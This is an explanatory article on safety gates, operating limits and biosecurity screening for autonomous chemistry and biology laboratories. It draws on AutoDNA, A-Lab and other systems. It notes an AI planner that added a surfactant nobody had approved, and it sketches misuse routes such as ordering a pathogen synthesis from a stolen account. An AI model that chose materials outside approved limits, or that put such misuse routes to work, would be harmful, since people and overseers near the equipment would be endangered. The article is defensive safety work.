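# Safety gates, risk estimates and operating limits for autonomous chemistry and biology laboratories

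## How an autonomous laboratory works and where harm can arise

In an autonomous laboratory, or self-driving laboratory, software selects experiments, runs them on automated equipment and uses the results to choose the next ones. Laboratory automation is much older. A pipetting robot repeats a protocol that a scientist wrote, and the scientist reads the results and decides what to try next. In an autonomous laboratory, software also makes that decision, usually for the length of one campaign, which is a series of experiments towards one objective under one set of approved limits.

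Such laboratories now work in several fields. The A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory operate, mixes and bakes powders in search of new materials. Sisson's *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (2026) reports that it works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. In Boston, Ginkgo Bioworks used an OpenAI language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT) to write recipes for making a protein. WKNO's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026) reports that the project ran more than 30,000 experiments in six months. The two companies' own paper, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports that the cost per gram of protein fell by 40%.

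A person cannot read every robot instruction at that pace, so safety depends largely on what people set up beforehand. Following one experiment through the machinery helps show what they have to set up.

### One experiment, from request to result

Researchers commonly divide an autonomous laboratory's work into a cycle of four stages: design, make, test and analyse. AutoDNA, a laboratory for nucleic acid experiments at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, runs the whole cycle. *Nature* published the team's paper on it in November 2026. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, an earlier preprint by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), describes the design in detail. In one demonstration, a user asked for a way to build short DNA strands with enzymes that would first maximise yield and then minimise time.

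The planner is the software that designs experiments. AutoDNA's planner is an agent, a program that uses a language model to choose its next steps and call other programs. For the DNA task, it called a literature-searching agent, which found two candidate buffers for a washing step. Another agent tracks the reagent inventory, and the planner drops any procedure that needs materials not in stock.

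To make the strands, the laboratory has to turn a procedure into machine commands. Every instrument comes with a device driver, software that converts a general command into the signals that one model of instrument accepts. AutoDNA adds a simpler layer on top, which its builders call "atomic services". A thermal cycler, a device that heats and cools tubes, offers two of these services, one to set the temperature and one to start. A programming agent extracts the services from the instruments' technical documents and then writes code with them. When Wu and colleagues removed this layer in another demonstration, the agent produced only pseudocode with no commands an instrument could run.

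Scheduling software decides when each command runs and on which device. In a trial with three simultaneous users, one procedure needed a heater that another user's experiment already occupied. AutoDNA rewrote the code to use a free thermal cycler. The three jobs together took 303.9 minutes, compared with 472.7 minutes for running them one after another. Two devices that are equivalent for an experiment can still differ in their maximum temperature, their ventilation or what stands next to them, so a safety check of the original code does not automatically cover the rewritten version.

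Testing depends on sensors and measuring instruments. Some monitor the experiment. A fluorometer, for example, measures the light a sample gives off. Others monitor the laboratory, such as the temperature of a block, the position of an arm, or whether a device is free.

At the analysis stage, AutoDNA's agents compared the measured yield with the target, proposed causes for the shortfall and revised the procedure. Over several rounds they added a surfactant and raised the concentrations of the enzyme and other ingredients, and the yield per step rose from 93.0% to 98.0%. The planner then shortened the reaction and stopped after the yield fell to 97.8%. Nobody had told it in advance that it could vary surfactants. Wu and colleagues consider this freedom an advantage, and scientifically it may well be one, but it also means that a laboratory can choose a material or condition that no person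 has assessed.

Mistakes at this stage carry forward because each result shapes the next experiment. In one cautionary case, the A-Lab's 2023 paper in *Nature* reported dozens of new materials, but outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Sisson reports that the paper was later corrected.

### AutoDNA's 200-hour run

In its longest reported demonstration, AutoDNA wrote a digital message into DNA, stored it, then sequenced the DNA to recover the message. The Chinese news portal 新浪网 (Sina) gives the figures from the *Nature* paper in *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026). The run lasted about 203.5 hours, or eight and a half days, and comprised 11,382 hardware steps, an average of one every 64 seconds. The laboratory synthesised and sequenced 78 DNA strands and recovered the original content exactly.

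The 2025 preprint describes an earlier run of the same task in more detail (162.9 hours, 25 instruments and 9,365 steps). Wu and colleagues counted each call to an atomic service, such as moving a tube or starting a heater, as one step. The message was a 46-byte quotation from Stephen Hawking. The planner split the request into subtasks and devised a code in which each strand held eight nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA), with four marking the strand's place in the message, three carrying data and one for error correction. For the synthesis, it retrieved the procedure from the earlier optimisation, which was stored in the system's knowledge base. The agents then wrote the procedures for preparing and sequencing the DNA, ran them and decoded the result.

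During the 203.5 hours, people mainly cleared away waste at intervals and refilled reagents and consumables when the system prompted them, according to 新浪网. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) reports that, across the AutoDNA project as a whole, people also built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, stepped in after a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. An "autonomous" laboratory can therefore still have people working in it. The person who empties the waste is the most exposed if it is dangerous, and someone who puts a bottle in the wrong rack can give every downstream program wrong information.

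The run is good evidence that software can keep a long molecular biology procedure going, but much weaker evidence about safety, because the work was fairly benign. Turner notes that the demonstrations covered only nucleic acids, with no manipulation of cells or animals. The system worked for a week with small tubes of enzyme at moderate temperatures, which does not show how it would handle a flammable solvent or a live pathogen.

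### Hazard, likelihood, severity and risk

Safety engineers define hazard, likelihood, severity and risk more strictly than everyday speech does. A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, such as a bottle of ether, a spinning centrifuge or a culture of infectious bacteria. Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs, and the number means little without a stated exposure, such as per action, per run or per year. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Risk combines likelihood and severity. Ether is equally flammable in a locked cabinet and beside a hot plate, so the hazard is the same, but the risk is much higher beside the hot plate.

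The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them and add up the possible outcomes:

risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

where each p is the likelihood of an outcome and each s its severity on some scale. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a procedure has a 1 in 100 chance of a small spill with severity 1, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fire with severity 1,000. Each contributes 0.01 to the total. Few laboratory managers would treat them alike, which is one reason to keep likelihood and severity visible separately and not rely on the product alone. The exposure matters just as much: a likelihood that seems negligible for one step may not be negligible over 11,382 of them.

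### Four sources of harm

Harm in an autonomous laboratory can come from a dangerous plan, a correct plan carried out incorrectly, incorrect information about the laboratory's state, or deliberate misuse. The accidents described below are hypothetical examples.

A dangerous plan is one that would cause harm even if every machine worked perfectly. For example, many kits for extracting DNA and RNA contain guanidine salts, which can release toxic gas when mixed with bleach. Many laboratories disinfect biological waste with bleach, so a planner might mistakenly add it to the waste from an extraction. A robot that was working correctly would still carry out that step.

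In wrong execution, the plan is sound but the laboratory carries it out incorrectly. Suppose a chemist approves a reaction that gives off heat, with one reagent added at 1 millilitre per minute so that the cooling can keep up. If the software that translates the plan writes 1 millilitre per second, the reagent is added sixty times too fast and the flask overheats. Unit errors like this are common enough in programming that AutoLabs, a system from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that turns experimental goals into robot instructions, checks for them explicitly. R&D World's *PNNL's self-correcting AI AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop* reports that AutoLabs checks unit consistency, transfers between plates and the timing of delays. A real but harmless execution error occurred in AutoDNA, where the programming agent left a reagent transfer out of its code for a nucleic acid test.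 The instruments would have processed empty wells, but the agent found and corrected the error.

Harm can arise even when the plan and the code are correct, if the records of the laboratory's state are wrong. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026), a preprint, lists silent failures, drift over time, contamination and sample mix-ups as persistent problems in biological experiments. For example, a heating block meant to inactivate a virus could fail without raising an error. The log would still show a completed cycle, so it would be reasonable for the scheduler to send the tube to a bench and for a technician there to open it without protection.

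Deliberate misuse differs from the other three because someone wants the harmful result. *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers*, an analysis of biosecurity risks, traces the problem to features that make these laboratories useful. Computer control exposes them to cyberattack, remote operation lets people use the equipment without entering the building, and linked instruments might complete a workflow, such as synthesising a pathogen, that no single instrument could. Turner argues that operational safety is not the same as biosecurity because an intruder could order such a synthesis from a stolen account and may not trigger any technical error.

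A safeguard against one source of harm can be useless against another. Before AutoDNA runs code on real instruments, it tests the code in a simulation that tracks liquid volumes and checks labware positions and instrument settings. In one experiment, 新浪网 reports, the simulation exposed an execution error in which the code tried to read a sample's fluorescence before the sample container was in the instrument. But volumes, positions and settings would all look normal in the bleach example, because none of them describes a chemical reaction. A simulation that starts from the laboratory's records also repeats anything false in them.

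### Why valid code can be dangerous

A command is valid when the driver recognises it and its values fall within the range the instrument accepts. A valid command can still be dangerous, depending mainly on what is in the vessel, whether the vessel is open and what happened to it earlier. For example, the same valid command can heat a block to 80 °C whether the block holds a tube of salt water or a sealed vial of diethyl ether, which boils at about 35 °C and may burst the vial.

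AutoDNA shows how a step that is sensible in one experiment could be hazardous in another. In the nucleic acid test, the programming agent had the robot arm close the tubes for incubation without being instructed to. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understood the need to prevent evaporation. Closing the lids was right for a watery mixture at 39 °C, but in a reaction that produces gas, it would cause pressure to build up in the tubes.

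The fact that a robot accepts its instructions also proves little. The final version of AutoLabs loaded instructions onto its robot every time for four of five benchmark experiments and had occasional problems with the fifth. The physical robot fully executed two of the five. Loading tests the format of the instructions, and even a completed run shows only that the robot could finish that run with those materials.

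### Safety gates and interlocks

A safety gate is a check that a proposed action must pass before it may proceed. The gate can allow the action, refuse it, alter it or refer it to a person. AutoDNA's simulation serves as a partial gate for execution errors, and AutoLabs includes human review before the robot starts. Because a gate acts before the equipment runs, it can check the whole plan, including the chemistry, the sequence of steps and who is making the request.

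An interlock works at the device, independently of the planner. For example, an interlock can stop a centrifuge from spinning while its lid is open, or cut power to a heater above a fixed temperature. Interlocks respond to very little, often a single switch or sensor, so they do not depend on knowing what caused the hazard. A separate heater cut-out works whether the overheating came from a bad plan, a unit error, a false log entry or an intruder, provided that its own sensor and switch work and that nobody can disable them through the software that controls the heater. The same cut-out would not detect bleach flowing into guanidine waste at room temperature. A laboratory therefore also needs gates to catch hazards that depend on context, with interlocks as a backup when a gate is wrong.

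### Accidents and near misses

The publicly recorded events at the A-Lab and AutoDNA are mostly interruptions. At the A-Lab, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or a shortage of an ingredient halts the work. A graduate student then receives an e-mail and a Slack message, logs in from bed, checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem. Sisson describes this as routine and mentions no harm from the spills. AutoDNA had the two coding errors described above and some equipment failures, though Turner does not say what failed. Safety engineers reserve "near miss" for an event that could have injured someone or caused serious damage but did not because of luck or late intervention, so reading an empty fluorometer hardly qualifies.

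Neither Wu and colleagues' preprint nor Turner's commentary mentions an injury, a fire or a release of dangerous material, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. Calculating an accident rate requires a count of accidents and a count of operating hours, and researchers who write a paper to show that their platform works have little reason to publish the number of accidents. Universities, equipment makers and insurers may hold incident files that outsiders never see. The public information is too sparse to support any accident rate for these two laboratories or to establish what has happened at others.

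## Writing the laboratory's operating limits

Because so few accidents are on public record, a laboratory's staff have to work out most of its operating limits in advance, from what they know about the materials and equipment. These written limits specify which materials, quantities, conditions, equipment and action sequences the laboratory may use. Some papers call them the "operational design domain", a term borrowed from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a car may drive itself.

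### From an inventory to a list of limits

Staff first list every material that could be in the laboratory during the campaign, including ingredients, expected products, cleaning agents and waste. They then list the equipment and the foreseeable ways it could fail. *PREVENT* (2025), which covers mobile chemistry robots, names spillages, broken glassware, contaminated gloves, dropped vials and vials in the wrong place in their racks. It also notes that the robots' lithium-ion batteries can explode in a fire, a hazard that a list of chemicals would not include.

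The next step is to find the harmful outcomes that these materials and failures could produce together, such as a fire, a burst vessel or a release of toxic gas. It helps to work backwards from each outcome to the conditions it requires. A burst vessel, for example, requires a closed container and something that raises the pressure inside it, such as heating, so a limit can forbid the closed container, the heating or the combination.

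Each limit has to refer to something the laboratory can measure or look up. For example, "avoid overheating" has to become "keep the heating block at or below 60 °C", which a machine can check. If no sensor measures the relevant quantity, someone has to add one or limit something else. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for autonomous laboratories, lists incidents in which reactions overwhelmed the cooling, robots collided with objects and misidentified materials led to incompatible mixtures. It traces such incidents to gaps in the limits, missing sensors and poor checking of AI-written procedures. The list can suggest entries for the inventory, but it gives no counts and so doesn't show how often these incidents happen.

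Finally, staff decide what happens when information is missing, for example when a bottle has no readable label or a thermometer stops reporting. If nobody does, the programmer's default applies, and the easiest default is to carry on. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up to *Safe-SDL* and shares several of its authors. It proposes three responses to out-of-date measurements or low confidence: take readings only, ask a person to confirm, or fall back to a safer mode. The design has not yet been validated on hardware.

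### The formal version

*Safe-SDL* expresses the limits as a set of permitted states. A state, x, is a list of everything relevant about the laboratory at one moment: temperatures, pressures and positions, which materials are where, the surroundings, and how far the procedure has got. Each limit becomes a function cᵢ(x) that is zero or negative when the laboratory respects the limit and positive when it does not. With m limits in total, the permitted set is:

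C = { x : cᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for every i from 1 to m }

The table translates five ordinary limits into this form. The numbers are illustrations.

| Limit in words | Constraint | A state that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The block stays at or below 60 °C | T − 60 ≤ 0, with T in °C | 65 °C gives +5 |
| The flask holds at most 8.0 mL | V − 8.0 ≤ 0, with V in mL | 9.5 mL gives +1.5 |
| Hydrochloric acid and bleach never share a vessel | a + b − 1 ≤ 0, where a and b are 1 if that material is present and 0 if not | Both present gives +1 |
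| The robot's gripper stays at least 150 mm from the hot flask | 150 − d ≤ 0, with d in mm | 100 mm gives +50 |
| Cooling water flows before heating starts | h − k ≤ 0, where h is 1 if the heater is on and k is 1 once a sensor has confirmed the flow | Heater on, flow unconfirmed gives +1 |

The last row works only because the state includes a record of progress. A snapshot of temperatures and positions would not show whether the laboratory had done the steps in the right order.

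The definition requires a state to satisfy every constraint, so a wide margin on one cannot make up for breaking another. A flask that is 1 °C too hot is outside its limits even if it is far below its volume limit. Adding up risks is different, because a low number in one place can offset a high one elsewhere. A gate also has to check the states that an action would lead to against the constraints, because the present state may be acceptable just before a robot pours bleach into acid.

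When an agent replaces a rejected action with one that satisfies the operating limits, the replacement can still spoil the data. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a Google system called VERID. An AI agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long, so the constraint came to 72.0 − 71.2 = +0.8 and the simulator rejected the move. The agent switched to seven tips, which span 63.0 mm and fit. But mixing left a film of dye inside those seven tips, which later added about 41% to the amount they delivered, so the eighth, dry tip looked faulty by comparison.

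The mathematical guarantees cover only the limits that someone wrote. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) tested a gate on simulated distillation. The gate approved the first steps of a harmful drift while all nine of its margins were on the safe side. In another case, it blocked the AI agent's attempt to return the process to its specification. The same limits were therefore too loose in one case and too strict in another, and checking that every constraint holds would not have revealed either fault.

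### Where the limits come from

Equipment limits and robot positions are fairly easy to measure. Limits on chemistry mostly come from recorded knowledge, and each kind of record has its own gaps.

*Hazard classifications* describe the dangers of a substance, such as catching fire, burning skin or causing cancer. Most countries base theirs on the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), the United Nations scheme that includes the pictograms on chemical bottles. The UN revises the GHS every two years, and regulators reclassify substances as evidence arrives, so a copied database gradually goes out of date. A classification covers the substance as supplied, so one with no listed hazards may still be dangerous when heated with something else. A substance may also lack a classification only because nobody has tested it.

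*Incompatibility tables* cover this gap for pairs of materials or chemical families. They go out of date as suppliers change formulations and the laboratory buys products the tables don't cover. Many tables also ignore concentration, temperature and the effect of a third ingredient. Empty cells are the most misleading part, because they can mean either that a pair is safe together or that nobody has examined it.

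*Equipment ratings* give the maximum temperature, pressure or load for a device, usually when it is new and fitted with the specified parts. Scratched glass and worn seals fail at lower values. People also tend to read the rating of the strongest part, such as a steel reactor, although the weakest part, such as a plastic fitting, sets the system's limit.

*Validated procedures* are the most specific source of operating limits, because someone has already done exactly the same work successfully. They stop being valid when a supplier, instrument or batch changes. They also don't cover conditions outside the tested range, including larger quantities, which lose heat more slowly.

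Incident records are under-used, but they can reveal hazardous combinations that no table lists. *Chemical Safety Ecosystem of the American Chemical Society* (2026) reports that the society set up its safety committee in 1963 partly because chemists were suffering predictable injuries that existing knowledge could have prevented. However, old records describe old equipment, and incidents may go unreported.

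Most of this knowledge is in prose, and somebody has to turn it into constraints. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, tried to automate this conversion. They collected 203 rules from safety manuals, GHS statements, chemical safety references and experts, and trained a language model to convert such rules into a fixed form. The form for "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite" on a bottle of hydrochloric acid records the kind of limit, the two substances, the actions it applies to (pour, transfer, mix), the condition to check, the severity and the response (block).

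On rules from sources it had not seen in training, the paper's best system reproduced the exact condition only 23.1% of the time. In simulated laboratories, the unsafe-event rate was 23.8% with the resulting checks, compared with 39.5% with checks written by the same kind of model without the extra training. This is an improvement, but the error rates are high enough that a chemist should read every converted rule before a laboratory relies on it.

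### Linking a reagent, a container and an instrument

A rule about ethanol is useless if the machine receives only the command "heat block 2 to 85 °C". Something has to connect the block to the ethanol. A knowledge graph does this by storing facts as links between things. In an illustrative case, the graph might hold:

- bottle 17 contains ethanol
- ethanol boils at 78 °C
- vial 3 was filled from bottle 17
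- vial 3 has a sealed cap
- vial 3 sits in heating block 2

Suppose one of the limits forbids heating a sealed container to within 10 °C of its contents' boiling point. The gate starts from block 2, follows the links to vial 3, its cap and its contents, and finds a boiling point of 78 °C. The highest permitted temperature is therefore 68 °C, so the gate rejects the command. If vial 3 held only water, the rule would allow the command.

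Bai, Mosbach and colleagues (2024), in *A dynamic knowledge graph approach to distributed self-driving laboratories*, connected two laboratories through a single graph of this kind. *A dynamic knowledge graph approach to self-driving chemical laboratories* (2023), a Cambridge thesis, describes how robots in Cambridge and Singapore used it to optimise the same reaction together over three days. Rihm, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *The Digital Lab Framework as part of The World Avatar*, propose extending the graph to the building and to the human and robotic "handlers" that move things around in it. This work was designed to share data and coordinate experiments, so it shows that the links are practical to maintain but does not measure how many accidents they would prevent.

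Errors in a graph's sources carry over into the graph, and it becomes wrong as soon as a technician moves vial 3 by hand without recording it. The graph can also list the wrong chemical. *Safe-SDL* describes an AI-directed synthesis that made an unwanted by-product with the same mass as the target. Mass spectrometry could not tell the two apart, and the system continued to the next steps with the wrong contents on record.

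Automatic labelling is another source of error. *LabBuilder* (2026), which designs virtual laboratories, uses an AI model to give each object tags such as "flammable", "oxidising", "acidic", "glass container" and "heat source", then compiles the tags into safety constraints. A wrong tag produces a wrong constraint, and a yes-or-no tag for "acid" treats vinegar and concentrated sulphuric acid alike. A graph used for real limits should therefore record where each fact came from and when someone last checked it.

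### A limit sheet for a small heated reaction

The limit sheet below is an illustration, not a procedure to copy. It is for a campaign that compares solid catalysts for making ethyl acetate, a common solvent, from ethanol and acetic acid. The reaction takes place in a 25 mL flask inside a ventilated enclosure. A water-cooled condenser above the flask turns vapour back into liquid, which returns to the flask.

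| Entry | Limit | Basis | If information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethanol, at least 99% pure | 5.0 mL per run | Classification: highly flammable | Refuse a bottle without a scanned label |
| Acetic acid, at least 99% pure | 3.0 mL per run | Classification: flammable, burns skin | Refuse a bottle without a scanned label |
| Catalyst R-1, an acidic resin | 0.50 g per run | Validated procedure | Refuse an unrecorded batch |
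| Catalyst K-7, a new solid | 0 g | No hazard data found | Refer to the named chemist |
| Any other material | 0 g or 0 mL | Not on the allow-list | Refuse |
| Liquid in the flask | 8.0 mL in total | Room for bubbling | Refuse if the volume is unknown |
| Flammable liquid in the enclosure | 100 mL in total | Size of a possible fire | Refuse further deliveries |
| Block temperature | 60 °C measured; highest setting 58 °C | Mixture can boil at about 70 °C; thermometer error 2 °C | Do not heat if the last reading is over 5 seconds old |
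| Flask opening | Open to the condenser whenever the block is above 30 °C | Prevents pressure build-up | Treat as closed and do not heat |
| Robot gripper | At least 150 mm from the flask when the block is above 40 °C | Measured layout | Stop the arm |
| Order of steps | Ventilation, cooling water, stirring, then heat | Validated procedure | Do not start the next step |
| Waste | Bottle W2 only, at most 80% full, no nitric acid | Incompatibility table | Refuse if the bottle's history is incomplete |
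| Duration | 240 minutes of heating per run; 20 runs | Approved campaign | Stop and refer |
| Approval | Version 1, with the approver's name and an expiry date | Laboratory policy | No runs |

The temperature row shows why a limit needs a stated basis. Mixtures of ethanol, ethyl acetate and water can boil at about 70 °C, lower than any of the three alone. Someone who looked up the ingredients separately would find that ethanol boils at 78 °C and ethyl acetate at 77 °C, and might set the limit at 70 °C without realising that the mixture could boil there. The temperature limit also doesn't prevent flammable vapour, which ethanol gives off even at room temperature, so the ventilation and the cap on quantity address that hazard.

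Suppose the planner proposes 4.0 mL of ethanol, 2.5 mL of acetic acid and 0.30 g of R-1, with the block set to 55 °C. The constraint values are −1.0, −0.5, −0.20 and −3, and the value for total volume is 6.5 − 8.0 = −1.5. If the other rows are also satisfied, the run can go ahead. If the planner writes the acid as "2500" with no unit, the gate should refuse the proposal rather than guess, because 2,500 microlitres is the approved amount but 2,500 millilitres would overfill the flask a hundredfold. If the planner replaces R-1 with K-7, the constraint value is 0.30 − 0 = +0.30, so the proposal goes to the chemist.

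The materials rows form an allow-list, which names what the laboratory may use and excludes everything else. A block-list names what is forbidden and permits the rest. Block-lists suit prohibited products, which the next section covers, but they are a poor main defence against accidents because they let through new or misspelled materials. An allow-list refuses these materials. AutoDNA's planner added a surfactant that nobody had suggested; under an allow-list, it could not have done so until someone had approved surfactants. An allow-list still needs rules about combinations, because two approved materials can be dangerous together.

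The approval row matters because limits are easy to change informally. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign at the University of Toronto in which an AI agent chose which samples to put through a chemical analyser. The agent drafted limits on the method, the samples and the number of injections (one injection is one measurement), and a researcher approved them. About 20 minutes later, the researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30 so that every sample could be measured. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change was made directly in the database, bypassing the approval step. This change was harmless, but someone could have raised a temperature the same way. A limit sheet should come with an amendment procedure that is quick enough for people to use.

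The software in Toronto refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 requests, for reasons such as a busy instrument or a sample already in the queue. No request used an unapproved method, so the campaign did not test the allow-list of methods. Liu and colleagues say that their checks do not assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous.

### Materials with no hazard data

Catalyst K-7 has no hazard data, and the laboratory can refuse it, refer it to a person or permit it at reduced scale.

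Refusal is the safest choice for the equipment and the people nearby, and it works when no staff are available. But it also blocks many harmless materials, and a campaign to test new catalysts would achieve little if the laboratory refused all of them.

Referring a request to a person can bring in knowledge that the records lack. A chemist may know that K-7 is a slightly modified version of a familiar resin, or that the way its maker dried it makes it prone to catch fire. But a person with no more information than the gate can only guess, and someone who receives fifty requests a day may start approving them by habit. The request should therefore state what information is missing, and the gate should treat the lack of a reply as a refusal.

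Allowing work only at reduced scale limits the severity of an accident but does not remove the hazard. It works best for heat, pressure and fire, where less material usually means less energy, and badly for substances that are dangerous in tiny amounts and for living organisms, which can multiply. The limit also has to cover the whole mixture. Some metal catalysts can ignite alcohol vapour, so 10 mg of K-7 above 5 mL of ethanol could start the same fire as 500 mg. The sheet would have to reduce the ethanol as well, and cap the number of small runs so that they do not add up to a large one.

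For most laboratories, a sensible default is to refuse automatically, let the planner refer the case, and allow small-scale work only after a person has ruled out extreme toxicity and ignition. *Safe-SDL* is similarly cautious about new reactions, using conservative assumptions about heat until experiments support a better model. Some AI safety tools have the opposite default. *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) instructs a model not to assume a hazard from missing information and to label a scene "non-hazardous" unless a definite violation appears. This may be reasonable for spotting visible violations without constant false alarms, but a laboratory that applied it to unknown chemicals would approve the ones it knew least about.

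### Do strict limits block discovery?

A serious objection to limit sheets is that they list only what people thought of, while researchers build autonomous laboratories partly to try things that people would not think of. The Toronto campaign, which compared six oxidants for making a dye, shows how a limit could exclude the best option. Potassium permanganate performed best, and no other oxidant gave more than about 8% of its product signal. Because permanganate is a strong oxidiser that can set fire to organic materials, a cautious author might well have left it off the list. The campaign would then have picked a much worse oxidant, and its data would not have revealed the mistake.

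The same campaign also supports the usual reply that hazardous options can remain available if quantities are small. Each reaction had a total volume of 0.2 mL, and the concentrations that Liu and colleagues give imply that even the strongest permanganate mixture contained only about 1.3 mg of permanganate. They do not present the small scale as a safety measure, but a limit of 2 mg of any strong oxidiser per well would have allowed the discovery that a ban would have prevented.

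Limits on the number of measurements seem to hurt performance less. Liu and colleagues replayed the stored data and let the agent measure only some of the 28 samples. The agent never found the best condition with one or two injections, found it in two of three attempts with four, and always found it with eight or more. When allowed all 28, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best sample on its 21st injection, compared with about the seventh under tighter limits. The evidence is thin, with one plate, one model and at most three attempts per limit. The test also limited only how many samples the agent could measure, so the best condition was always among its choices.

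Staged tests let the chemist extend the reply to larger quantities and harsher conditions. The chemist might permit 10 mg of K-7 in 0.5 mL of liquid at room temperature, then the same mixture at 40 °C, then 50 mg at 58 °C, requiring a stated result before each step. A later section covers the evidence needed to widen a limit this way. Some discoveries will still be lost, because a reaction may need a temperature or pressure that no early stage allows. Small tests can also give false reassurance. A tiny vessel loses heat so quickly that a reaction that releases a lot of heat may barely warm it, but the same mixture could boil over in a large flask.

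## Limits on biological work and dangerous products

Most limits on the sheet for making ethyl acetate guard against accidents, such as a fire or a burst flask. A laboratory could respect all of them and still make a dangerous product. If a user asks for a toxin, the run will pass an accident check as long as the pumps deliver the right volumes and the heating block holds its temperature.

Checking a run for accident risks requires knowing the volumes, temperatures, positions and the properties of the materials, while checking it for misuse requires knowing what it would produce, who wants the product and why. Biologists use the word "biosafety" for protecting people and the environment from accidental exposure, and "biosecurity" for preventing theft and deliberate misuse.

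Unlike faulty equipment, a person who wants a forbidden product can respond to a refusal by trying again. Staff should therefore review each user's refused requests together instead of treating each refusal as a separate error.

### Containment and approved biological work

Biological laboratories match their precautions to the organism and the work. Many countries use four biosafety levels, and the table gives standard examples.

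| Level | Example organism | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli* | Lab coats, hand-washing, disinfected benches |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access; a ventilated safety cabinet for work that creates droplets |
| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | Inward airflow, filtered exhaust, all open work in cabinets |
| 4 | Ebola virus | An isolated suite with air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets |

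The biosafety level depends on the room, the equipment and the training of the staff, so software cannot raise it. A gate can compare the level an organism requires with the level of the room and refuse any mismatch. It also has to account for the procedure, because spinning, shaking and forceful pipetting can release fine droplets that people inhale. If a planner speeds up a mixing step, that step may need a safety cabinet.

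AutoDNA's scheduler moved a heating step to a free device. If a scheduler does the same with a live culture on shared equipment, the culture may leave the enclosure that made the work safe. The sample's record should therefore keep the containment requirement wherever the scheduler sends the sample.

Contamination can also carry an organism into a sample not approved for it. In the VERID experiment with dye-coated pipette tips, Delley and colleagues calculated that the film added 4.9 microlitres to each transfer. With living bacteria, a much smaller volume could start a new culture in the next well. Common controls include fresh tips for every transfer, separate areas for clean and used materials, and blank wells that should stay free of growth. If something grows in a blank, the laboratory should hold the whole plate, since neighbouring samples may also contain the wrong organism.

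Institutions usually require a committee to review work with pathogens or genetically modified organisms before it starts. The committee looks at the organism, any genes the researchers will add, the procedures, the room and the people. This kind of review is hard to apply to a planner that generates new directions as it works. Wu and colleagues let AutoDNA choose its own variables, which would leave a committee unsure what it was approving.

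One solution is for the committee to approve combinations of strain, gene and procedure. Suppose it allows a laboratory to grow strain A and to insert a gene into strain B, and the planner then proposes inserting that gene into strain A. The strain, gene and procedure each have approval, so a gate that checks them against separate lists would pass the proposal. If the gate checked the combination instead, it would refer the proposal back to the committee.

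### Why a small quantity does not limit the harm

A cap on ethanol works because a fire cannot burn more fuel than is present. Living organisms can make more of themselves. While food and space last, a culture that doubles every d hours grows from N₀ cells to N cells after t hours:

N = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

Suppose a bacterium doubles every half hour. One cell becomes about a million in ten hours. A culture started with a thousandth as many cells reaches the same size only about five hours later, because ten doublings multiply the number of cells by 1,024.

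Incubation time can therefore matter more than the starting amount. In the OpenAI and Ginkgo project, reactions normally incubated for 20 hours, but *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that some ran for up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy. These reactions made protein without growing cells, so the delay carried no risk of extra growth. In the illustrative culture, ten extra hours would allow another millionfold increase if the food lasted.

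An organism in a flask stops growing when its food runs out, but one that escapes and infects people can keep multiplying in new hosts. The eventual harm therefore depends much more on how it spreads than on how much escaped. US rules on dangerous biological agents reflect this by exempting small amounts of some toxins, which cannot replicate, but not small amounts of live listed viruses or bacteria.

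For living organisms, a limit sheet should specify the exact strain, the containment, the maximum incubation time and the route for removing waste. Before anyone opens the container elsewhere, the sheet should also require evidence beyond the heater's log that the treatment killed the organism.

### Screening DNA and RNA

DNA and RNA are nucleic acids, the molecules that carry genetic instructions. DNA does not multiply by itself, but it may encode a toxin or part of a pathogen, so companies that make DNA to order screen both the sequence and the customer. The first organised screening efforts came from an industry consortium in 2009 and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) in 2010, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US non-profit that brings together researchers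 and companies.

Sequence screening compares an order with databases of known sequences to find the closest match. According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), the 2010 HHS guidance applies further checks if the best match is unique to an organism or toxin on a US control list. The company contacts the customer to find out whether they have authority to use the sequence and a legitimate purpose. A vaccine laboratory with the right permits can therefore still receive its order. Customer screening can raise a concern even when the sequence does not. The guidance was voluntary, but it reminded companies of binding export and security laws.

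Later US guidance also covers users of synthetic DNA and makers of benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory produce its own DNA. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from ASPR, the HHS agency for emergency preparedness, encourages customers to offer proof of legitimacy when they know an order contains a sequence of concern. It also notes that customers understand their sequences best and may pass the DNA on to others.

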